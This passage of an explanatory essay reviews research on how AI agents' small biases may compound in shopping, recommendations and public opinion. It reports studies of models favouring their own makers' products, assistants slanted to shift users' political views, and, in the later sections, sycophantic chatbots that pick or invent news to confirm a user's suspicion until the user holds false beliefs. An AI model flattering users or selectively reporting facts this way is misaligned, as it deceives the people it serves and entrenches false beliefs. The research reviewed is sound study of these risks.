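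The researchers fitted a standard model of choice. Each product has a score U, which adds up the effects of its features, and the probability of buying it is e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all eight products. A feature that adds β to the score therefore multiplies the product's odds by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4 the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time. (The figures for row and price follow from the study's estimates by the same formula.)

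| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| First row instead of second | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Position strongly affected the choices of two of the three agents. A seller who moved up to the first row could charge about 113% more without losing sales when the buyer was Claude Sonnet 4, about 91% more when it was GPT-4.1, and 17% more when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made no clear difference for Claude or GPT, and weakened the effect in Gemini without removing it. The effect persisted when the agents read a plain text list instead of a page, so screen layout doesn't explain it.

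Instructions to put price first worked much better, making all three agents far more sensitive to price and nearly eliminating the advantage of the "Overall Pick" badge, although some position bias remained. Users can therefore offset much of the bias by saying what matters to them, but people often delegate a purchase because they don't want to think about it.

All three agents responded to the badges, prices and ratings in the same direction. If a platform shows every shopper the same endorsed product, the badge biases their agents' choices toward that same product. However, human shoppers also favour endorsed products and those near the top of a page. Allouah and colleagues didn't test people in the same shop, so their results don't show how much sales would change if shoppers let agents choose for them.

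### Market shares that change with the model

The agents agreed much less about which product to buy. During the study Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished one, and Allouah and colleagues repeated some of the trials with the same products. The bestselling office lamp and toilet paper both changed brand, and one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share. The preview version had slightly favoured the second row, while the finished version clearly favoured the first. Its preference for the first row grew between early August and late September 2025, although the model's name stayed the same.

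A bias that reverses with an update can't push a market in one direction for long. But a lamp maker could still lose much of its business overnight, even if the bias averaged out to zero over several years.

These models are all more than a year old. A later poster for the study, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reports the same broad pattern. The endorsement raised sales, the sponsored badge lowered them, and the effect of position varied between models. According to the paper's abstract, agents have become better at simple tasks where one product is clearly best, but strong position biases remain.

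Sellers can also adapt. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the description of one randomly chosen product in each category, using only its real features. Market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which agent did the buying. Three-quarters of cases showed no clear change, but the gains in the rest were large. One new description of a mouse pad raised its market share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer and about 5 with Claude Sonnet 4, with no clear gain with Gemini.

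Only one seller at a time had this help. If all eight rewrote their descriptions, some of the gains would presumably cancel. Competition among sellers would offset some of the bias, but it would reward sellers who write well for agents.

### Popular choices and narrower ones

In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (slang for someone with conventional tastes), Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), from Columbia Business School and the University of Antwerp, studied whether agents make people's choices more alike. They compared a generic agent, which knew nothing about the user, with a personalised one.

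Their first study used old data on the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed. They gave a generic and a personalised GPT-4o agent pairs of pages that a user already followed and asked each agent to recommend one. The personalised agent also had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a profile based on their status updates. Since the user had chosen both pages, picking one at random gives a fair sample of their tastes. Both agents chose slightly more popular pages than random picks did, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one.

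In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. Agents based on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items from the same lists. This time the personalised agent worked from a 20-line summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations. The table compares the agents' choices with the people's own, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
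|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the items | 2.20 higher | 0.74 lower |
| Spread across categories | 0.29 wider | About the same |
| Difference in meaning between items | 0.29 greater | 0.18 smaller |

The personalised agent leaned toward popular items in the first study and away from them in the second. The studies used different models, different information about the user and different baselines, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the direction. The generic agent leaned toward popular items in both studies.

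A generic agent knows nothing about the individual, so choosing what is popular for everyone can be its best option. But if 40% of viewers would choose one film and 30% would choose each of two others, always picking the first raises that film's share from 40% to 100%. Agents with personal information no longer have this reason to choose what is popular, but the personalised agents narrowed the range of what each person got. With most of them, someone with unusually varied tastes was generally no more likely than anyone else to receive a varied selection. The exceptions were agents that had seen the person's earlier choices of the same kind of item, though these also narrowed the selection more.

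In the second study, Matz and colleagues also tested what happened when people made the choices themselves. Each participant could choose from all 150 items, which were sorted randomly, by a generic ChatGPT or by a personalised one. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied people's choices were. A bias that has a large effect when the agent chooses may therefore have very little effect when the agent only sorts the options. However, a sorted list is weak advice, and people might have followed an explicit recommendation more closely.

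### Models that favour their own makers

When each model favours its own maker, agents from rival companies are biased in different directions. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Claude", beside each. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with the good words and Claude's with the bad ones 90% of the time.

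The preference disappeared when the same model was used through OpenAI's programming interface, where the figure was 51%, about what chance would give. Without the website's standing instructions, the model apparently had no information about which model it was. Adding one line identifying it as ChatGPT brought the figure back to 91%. When the line identified it as Claude, the figure fell to 0.4%, meaning it favoured Claude almost every time. The same thing happened when the line named an invented model, Kingo.

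Lehr and colleagues then posed as managers and asked AI models to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. Each case mentioned one AI model favourably or said that the product ran on it. The models gave the higher rating to the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. For example, when GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the safety of a chatbot running on GPT at 4.77 out of 7 and one running on Gemini at 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12 respectively.

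Most of the differences were less than a quarter of a point, which a person reading one report would hardly notice. But the ratings varied little from one run to the next, so when two products were close, a small difference would lead an agent that buys whichever it rates higher to make the same choice nearly every time.

When competing companies' AI agents each favour their own maker's products, the biases only partly cancel. Suppose three AI companies sell equally good products, and each company's agent redirects to its own maker a tenth of the purchases that would have gone to rivals. If the agents have 60%, 30% and 10% of users, the companies' sales shares go from a third each to 36%, 33% and 31%, so most of the bias cancels, but the company with the most popular agent still gains.

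This bias matters only for choices that involve the AI companies or their partners, but the results for Kingo suggest it could spread further. Models given the Kingo identity also favoured Kingo's maker, which is equally fictional. A retailer that gives an agent its own brand name might therefore make the agent favour the retailer's goods without instructing it to, but the experiments didn't test this.

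### When agents respond to one another

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents that react to each other, unlike the agents discussed so far, which each chose alone. Two agents meet at random and each picks one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few meetings, and after many rounds the group usually settles on one word.

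The researchers compared each model's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word that groups of 24 agents settled on. In some cases, interaction strengthened the initial lean. In others, the individual agents had no preference, but the group nearly always chose the same word. With the pair "straight" and "gay", groups tended to settle on the word that individual agents had initially disfavoured. This can happen because an agent's later choices depend on how it responds to its memories as well as on its initial lean.

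The direction also varied between models. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", even though the individual agents' first choices were nearly identical. Testing one agent at a time wouldn't have revealed the difference.

Larger groups of agents were more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" 63% of the time in the smallest population reported, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one the chance events average out and leave only the systematic bias, just as averaging many answers does.

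Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large population with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term is the rate at which agents leave state k, and the sum is the rate at which they enter it. The equation has no random term, so the starting point and the model's responses fully determine where the group ends up. Real groups became this predictable at sizes ranging from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

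Most runs used stored probabilities from the models rather than live models, though the two methods gave closely matching results. More importantly, every agent in a group was the same model and was rewarded for agreeing with the others. Shopping agents have no such incentive, and a mixture of rival models might behave differently.

Shopping agents can still influence one another through what they leave behind. All three agents in the simulated shop favoured products with more reviews, and purchases generate reviews. Suppose a bias multiplies the odds of buying one of two otherwise identical products by q, and the ratio of their reviews eventually matches the ratio of their sales, r. If γ is the weight that the agent gives to the logarithm of the number of reviews, sales settle where

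r = q × r^γ, so r = q^(1/(1−γ))

A bias of q = 1.1 would by itself give the favoured product 52% of sales. At the study's estimates of γ, feedback from reviews would raise that share to 54% for Claude Sonnet 4 (γ = 0.42), 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (γ = 0.50) and 59% for GPT-4.1 (γ = 0.74). The share then levels off because γ is below 1. If γ were above 1, a small early lead could grow until one product had nearly the whole market.

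### A small bias at every stage

A bias can also grow when one decision determines which options reach the next. Suppose a company's agents search for suppliers, draw up a shortlist, compare the candidates and place the order. Half the suppliers are established and half are new, and the two groups are equally good on average. At each of the four stages, an established supplier is 1.2 times as likely to get through as a new one.

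If equal numbers of new and established suppliers enter a selection process, and established suppliers are 1.2 times as likely to pass each stage, new suppliers make up 1/(1 + 1.2), or 45%, of those remaining after one stage. The bias compounds with each stage, so after four their share falls to 1/(1 + 1.2⁴), or 33%. If a million companies each award one contract through a one-stage process, new suppliers lose about 45,000 contracts compared with an even split. More companies would increase that total, but new suppliers' share would still be 45%.

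The best-known demonstration is a 1996 simulation of workplace promotions by the psychologists Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich. Their simulated company had several levels, and men had a small advantage in performance ratings. Employees left at random, and the best-rated people from the level below replaced them. Although the advantage was small in any one round, few women ended up at the top.

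Two of them later extended the work in *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), which modelled companies of three sizes. The largest had 27,531 managers on seven levels, from 20,160 at the bottom to one chief executive. The paper compared biases of 1% and 5%. In this kind of simulation, the percentage is the share of the variation in ratings that sex explains. A 5% bias is larger than it sounds, because with equal numbers of men and women it puts their average ratings about 0.46 standard deviations apart.

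When Robison-Cox and colleagues combined the 5% bias with random one-year career delays for women, women made up 6% of chief executives in the large company, 13% in the medium one and 16% in the small one. One level down, the shares were 11%, 18% and 21%. The delays seem to have added little, since they say the results resembled those for the bias alone. But elsewhere in the article they report that a 5% bias left women's share of the upper levels above 17%, so the exact shares are less reliable than the pattern. Women's share near the top was smaller in larger companies because people had to win more competitions to get there.

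Part of this effect comes from how selective the process is overall. With a gap of 0.46 standard deviations and normally distributed ratings, women make up 41% of the top half by rating but only 22% of the top 1%. One very strict selection can therefore skew the outcome as much as several mild ones, so a small bias matters even without a long chain of decisions when an agent chooses one product from 10,000.

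The 1996 result depends on demanding conditions. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated it and found that the effect takes decades of ordinary promotion rounds to appear. It also requires a constant gap between the average ratings of men and women, the same spread of ratings in both groups, and people leaving at random at a low, constant rate. When more people left, or when leaving depended more on performance, the bias had less cumulative effect. A difference in the spread of ratings could matter more than a difference in the averages.

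Some of these conditions fit AI agents better than they fit companies. Agents can complete the equivalent of decades of promotion rounds in an afternoon, and the same version of a model applies the same bias each time. But buyers can return bad products and drop bad suppliers. If new suppliers are as good as established ones, those that win contracts should keep them, and later rounds will start from a fairer pool.

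### Do small effects accumulate?

The psychologist Robert Abelson used baseball in 1985 to argue that small effects can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that batters get a hit in 27% of attempts on average, and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Skill then explains only about 0.3% of the variance in the result of a single attempt. Over 500 attempts, luck mostly averages out, and skill explains about 61% of the variance in the players' averages. David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued more generally in 2019 that small effects can have large consequences when they accumulate over time or across many people.

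Farid Anvari and colleagues replied in 2023 that researchers have to show that an effect accumulates rather than assume it. People can get used to a repeated influence (habituation), and opposing forces can cancel it. In baseball, a season's total is by definition the sum of its parts, and skill doesn't wear off after the first few attempts. A person's trust in a brand isn't a sum in this sense. The tenth recommendation might add nothing to the first nine, or it might annoy the person into trying something else.

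Both sides seem right about different things. Purchases are more like hits than opinions, because each one is a separate event and the sales add up unless something offsets them. The burden of proof that Anvari and colleagues describe seems appropriate for the separate claim that agents come to favour a brand more strongly over time.

The supplier example assumes that every stage makes a fresh, biased comparison. If the shortlisting agent instead repeats the search agent's test on the same information with the same pass mark, the bias doesn't accumulate, because every supplier that passed once will pass again. New suppliers' share then stays at 45% instead of falling to 33%. A chain of four agents may contain only one biased decision, so researchers would have to record which options each stage removes.

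Matz and colleagues come closest to showing that bias grows over a sequence of delegated choices. Their agents' selections lost more distinctiveness and variety when the agents picked items one at a time than when they picked a whole set at once. Each choice may have built on the last. But the difference could also arise without compounding, if agents consider variety when picking a set but choose the most likely option each time they pick a single item.

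### A chain with and without a human check

Habituation offers little protection against bias when no person is involved in the choices. Repeated orders from one supplier don't make a model more likely to try another, unless its developer has given it a memory and a reason to vary. Anything that offsets the bias has to come from outside, such as refunds, competing sellers, a rival agent with a different bias or an update to the model.

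How much a person can reduce the bias depends on what they can see. In the supplier example, a manager who draws up the shortlist fairly removes one of the four biased stages. The ratio of established to new suppliers falls from 2.07 to 1.2³, or 1.73, and new suppliers' share rises from 33% to 37%. The manager can't restore suppliers that the search agent has already dropped. Someone who only approves the final order can do even less, because they can't tell from one reasonable supplier that the process favours a certain kind. To find the bias, they would need to check a random sample of the suppliers rejected at every stage.

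The check can also weaken with repetition, because a manager who has approved fifty sensible orders may approve the next one without reading it. If the manager approves everything, the result is the same as it would be without a manager, although the company's records will show that a person made the decision. The manager may also prefer established suppliers, in which case the check adds a fifth biased stage.

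Some designs leave only doubtful cases to the person. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a shopping agent that can recommend a product, shortlist it, put it in the cart, go to the checkout or buy it. A second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information and judges whether they justify the purchase. If they don't, a controller stops the agent at a confirmation step, where the shopper decides.

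Such a controller could prevent an unsuitable purchase without asking the shopper about every item. It would be less useful against a small shared bias. If ten lamps all meet the shopper's stated needs, each would pass the check, so an agent that always bought the one in the top row would never trigger a confirmation.

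## Opinions on public questions: convergence or entrenchment

An assistant's answer to a question about the death penalty or immigration may show both a political lean, which pulls every user toward the same view, and sycophancy, which pushes each user further into the view they already hold. Whether public opinion converges or splits depends on which bias is stronger.

### Assistants built to lean

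Much of the evidence that people take up an assistant's political views comes from assistants that researchers slanted on purpose. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue one side, and this affected the views they expressed both in the post and in a survey afterwards.

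Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about public issues while an assistant offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports that participants' attitudes converged toward the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and says attitudes shifted even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

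Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and didn't notice the slant or the change in their own views. Warning people beforehand or telling them afterwards didn't reduce the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because both methods have worked against misinformation. One possible reason is that a warning doesn't show people what they would have written without the suggestions.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) let people talk freely with a model instead. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave each a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. In one task, participants played a mayor and divided money among four services, once before discussing it with the model and once after. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for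 people whose model leaned against their party.

| Group | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Each group therefore moved about 8% of the budget toward the other party's priorities after a conversation that typically ran to about five messages.

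In the other task, participants gave opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On subjects that conservatives tend to support, the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who had talked with the conservative model as for those who had talked with the neutral one.

Fisher and colleagues' results mostly count against entrenchment, although they write that people whose model shared their politics shifted even more strongly. People whose model opposed their politics made the largest budget changes. On conservative subjects, Republicans with a conservative model didn't clearly differ from those with a neutral one, though the former may have had little room to become more conservative.

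About 54% of the people with a slanted model recognised the slant, and their opinions seem to have shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from recognising it. People who said they knew more than average about AI shifted less in a few comparisons, but that knowledge could not be assigned at random, so something else may explain the difference.

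Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation, and the shift Williams-Ceci reports also comes from a survey after the task, so neither result shows how long the change lasts. That matters less for an assistant than for a campaign advert, because someone who uses the same assistant every day encounters its bias again each day. The larger limitation is that the researchers chose the biases, so the experiments show that an assistant's bias can shift people's opinions but not which way ordinary assistants lean.

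### How deployed assistants lean

Fisher's neutral model shows how much the answer depends on the test. On the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, it scored as centrist and declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions. Yet it made both Democrats and Republicans more liberal when they discussed two subjects that liberals tend to support, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act, a US wildlife protection law. The questionnaire missed this effect, which may reveal a hidden lean or may mean that most people warm to a wildlife law once somebody explains it.

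In a Yale study, people read about historical events in either Wikipedia text or a chatbot's default summaries. According to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, opinions averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the chatbot, where higher means more liberal. The gap is small, and one of the researchers had thought the study might well find nothing. But it is probably the best available guide to the effect of ordinary use, because nobody had told the chatbot to slant its summaries. The comparison was also with Wikipedia, and someone who would otherwise have read a partisan website might have moved by more.

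*AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models rewrote social media posts on contested topics, they consistently changed the posts' direction, even when told to preserve the meaning. People who never use an assistant are also exposed to this lean when they read the posts.

In the widest comparison, *Financial Times* data journalist John Burn-Murdoch had chatbots discuss 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a US political survey, with simulated users. Half of the users had no political background and half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs, according to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged users toward the centre-left by similar amounts, while Grok nudged them toward the centre-right.

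These labels depend on where the scale puts its centre. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, points out that most Americans seem to be left of centre on Burn-Murdoch's charts. After an exchange with him, the blogger concluded that the data accentuate the differences between the two parties' voters, and that the far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, a "centre-left" answer is to the right of Obama, and the same answer might count as centrist in a survey with a wider range of questions.

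Grok's lean also offsets the other models' leans only if the models have similar users. If conservatives choose Grok and liberals choose ChatGPT, each group gets an assistant that leans toward its own side, and the two fixed-direction biases together act like a user-relative one. Burn-Murdoch allowed for this by using polling on which party's supporters prefer which chatbot.

### The case for convergence

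The philosopher Dan Williams makes the optimistic argument in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He argues that social media moved power from experts to the public, while language models are "a technocratising force" that returns influence to expert opinion (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Williams thinks people may accept expert opinion from a chatbot because it doesn't condescend to them the way human experts sometimes do. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, he compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts for citizens and officials.

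Burn-Murdoch's column later that month supplied data. In the extract in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he reports that every chatbot nudged hardliners on both sides toward the middle, even when it had information about their politics. Chatbots also almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, beliefs that are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population. He adds that there is a commercial reason to expect this, since AI companies compete to sell accurate tools and may face liability for harmful content.

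James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), objects that no people took part. The simulated users were language models, and Burn-Murdoch calculated their new opinions with a formula, giving 80% of the weight to the user's first position and 20% to the chatbot's reply. Rosen-Birch says the 20% is based on a study in *Science* of models instructed to persuade, and that its results don't carry over to ordinary answers. That study appears to be the one described in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). The LSE article also reports that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, which is a reason to doubt that chatbots will persuade people of the truth.

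He also says that the column ignores sycophancy. This isn't quite fair, since half of the simulated users had political personas for the chatbots to flatter. The formula itself is a bigger problem. Put opinions on a scale from −1 to +1, and let x be the user's position and r the reply's:

new position = 0.8x + 0.2r

Under the formula, a user at +0.8 who gets a reply at +0.4 ends at +0.72, and a user whose chatbot echoes them stays at +0.8. Users become more extreme only when the reply is more extreme than they are, so agreement has no effect by assumption. Burn-Murdoch has good evidence that chatbots' replies are more moderate than hardliners' views, but his method can't test whether agreement makes people more extreme, which is the point in dispute.

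### What agreement does

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that people's views became more extreme and that people became surer of themselves than they had reason to be. Later work cites it, including *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). Cheng and colleagues similarly found that approval makes people in a quarrel surer they were right. But agreement had no clear effect on intellectual humility in a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, though that trial was about personal matters.

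Chatbots seem to adapt their politics to the user. *AI Pandering* tested this with simulated users who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in the manner of various political personas, without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. Depending on the persona, they also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

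This seems to contradict Burn-Murdoch, but both can be right. If a chatbot would give a stranger an answer at 0 but gives a user at +0.8 an answer at +0.4, it has pandered to the user, yet its answer is still more moderate than the user's view. The data on replies can't settle the argument, because the effect on the user depends on whether they notice how far the answer is from their view or how much it agrees with them.

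### How an ideal reasoner goes wrong

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that a flattering chatbot can mislead even careful people. They built the model to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot, but it applies to any question with a true answer.

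Suppose a vaccine is safe, but a user thinks there is a 50% chance it is dangerous. Two news items appear each day, each either good or bad for the vaccine. Chandra and colleagues set the probability that an item is bad at 0.4 if the vaccine is safe and 0.6 if it is dangerous. One round goes as follows.

1. The user says she suspects the vaccine is dangerous.
2. The chatbot looks at the day's two items.
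3. A sycophantic chatbot tells her about a bad one, and makes one up if there is none.
4. She takes the report as an honest, random choice and updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

P(dangerous | bad item) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

She is more likely to voice suspicion in the next round, because what she says in the model depends on what she believes. A second bad item raises her belief to 69%. Once she has heard twelve more bad items than good ones, she is over 99% sure of something false. She calculates correctly throughout, and her only mistake is to trust how the chatbot chose the items.

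Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Simulated users almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that was always sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate measurably. All the users started from even odds, and chance in the early rounds sent some toward the truth and others away from it. In this model, sycophancy can therefore split people who start with no opinion.

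Forbidding the chatbot to invent news only partly helps. If the vaccine is safe, at least one of the two news items is still bad 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so on most days the chatbot can use true news to confirm her suspicion that the vaccine is unsafe. An item chosen at random would be bad 40% of the time. Someone who suspects the vaccine is safe gets true confirmation more often, 84% of the time, so false certainty is less common than when the chatbot can invent news.

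Warning the user also helps only partly. If she knew that the chatbot always picked the most agreeable true item, a bad item should raise her belief to 57% instead of 60%. But she has to work out how sycophantic the chatbot is from the conversation. In the simulations, warned users went wrong much less often than unwarned ones, but when up to half of the replies were sycophantic, they still went wrong more often than users of an impartial chatbot. When more than half were sycophantic, they tended to notice and stop trusting the chatbot. For warned users, a chatbot restricted to facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selectively chosen facts are harder to spot than false ones.

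Fisher's slanted models worked similarly. They used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral model but stressed different considerations, such as fairness for the liberal version and safety and veterans for the conservative one.

The user in the model gets information only from the chatbot, so the model is a poor description of how most people form their politics. Chandra and colleagues also treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist being misled, which is doubtful. A stubborn person who hardly responds to evidence would learn less than the ideal reasoner but would be much harder to mislead.

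### Which pull is stronger

Together, the two pulls can sort people into two moderate camps rather than producing consensus or polarisation. Suppose, using invented figures, that each round of conversations moves everyone a fifth of the way toward the middle, and that agreement also pushes each person 0.05 outward toward their own side. Someone at +0.8 then moves in to +0.69, while someone at +0.1 moves out to +0.13. Over many rounds, everyone ends up near +0.25 or −0.25, where the two pulls balance. A researcher who studied only hardliners would see them soften and report convergence, while one who studied only undecided people would see them pick a side and report divergence.

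From Arse to Elbow asks why Burn-Murdoch's results don't show most people bunched in the middle if chatbots draw people's opinions together. It suggests that the chatbots' tendency to agree with users hinders this convergence.

The balance probably depends on how people ask. In Fisher's opinion task, 81% of opening messages were questions like "What is covenant marriage?" and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's view. An assistant can't agree with an opinion it hasn't seen, so these questions mostly expose people to its default lean. In the budget task, participants showed the model their own plan first and 48% asked what it thought, which gave it much more opportunity to be sycophantic. Memory would have a similar effect, since user profiles made models agree more in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

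Convergence therefore seems more likely on unfamiliar factual questions, and entrenchment on familiar questions of value, where the assistant has no factual reason to disagree with the user. Assistants that remember their users would make entrenchment more likely. No study has yet tested this directly. A trial would need to give people either a default or a personalised assistant and follow their opinions for months.

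Both effects may also turn out to be small. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes minds. This is a forecast, not a measurement, but it is a fair reminder that experiments make people discuss politics with a chatbot, which they don't have to do in ordinary life.

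### If the chatbot replaces the friend

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) simulates what might happen if students took their worries to a chatbot instead of a friend. The 20 simulated students chat and quarrel, and when stressed they may turn to a classmate or to a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second call to the language model converts each chatbot conversation into changes in the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. In all ten classrooms tested, students whose chatbot was told to be affirming ended up less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than students without one.

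The rules guarantee part of this result. A stressed student whose dependence is D consults the chatbot with probability D, and the chance of talking with classmates is 0.45 − 0.3D at each opportunity. If D rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the chance of talking with classmates falls from 42% to 27%. The rules also ensure that confiding in a classmate after a quarrel always ends in reconciliation, and that self-reliance never falls without a chatbot.

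The simulated students have no political opinions, and the model's numbers don't measure anything about real students. The model is useful only for showing a possible loop, in which the chatbot's agreement makes people rely on it more and talk less to anyone who might contradict it. But in the three-week trial, the chatbot's agreement didn't reduce the time people spent with others.

### When everyone gets the same answer

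If assistants do pull people toward expert opinion, much of that influence is beneficial. A public that stops believing vaccines cause autism is better informed, even if its views have become more alike. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes separating beneficial from harmful influence in a way people could accept as legitimate as a central challenge. The distinction is easy to draw for vaccines and autism, but not for most political questions.

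When everyone relies on the same source, even an accurate one, they all make the same mistakes. Suppose people get their facts from ten outlets, each right 80% of the time with independent errors, and then all switch to one assistant that is right 95% of the time. Everyone is better informed on average. But all ten outlets would be wrong together on only about one question in 10 million, so there was nearly always an outlet to contradict a mistake. With the assistant, everyone is wrong together on one question in twenty, and nothing they read gives them a reason to check. Real outlets copy one another, so the actual difference is smaller.

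American television in the 1960s had some of this problem. On a typical evening, about 90% of viewers watched the news on one of three networks, which relied heavily on official sources. The country broadly agreed on the facts, which made it easier for the government to mislead the public about the Vietnam War. *From Arse to Elbow* similarly complains that chatbots will be wrong wherever expert opinion is wrong or incomplete, and that some of today's fringe views may turn out to be right. An assistant could reduce this problem by including how sure the experts are and what the best-informed dissenters think, as long as it gave every user the same account of both.
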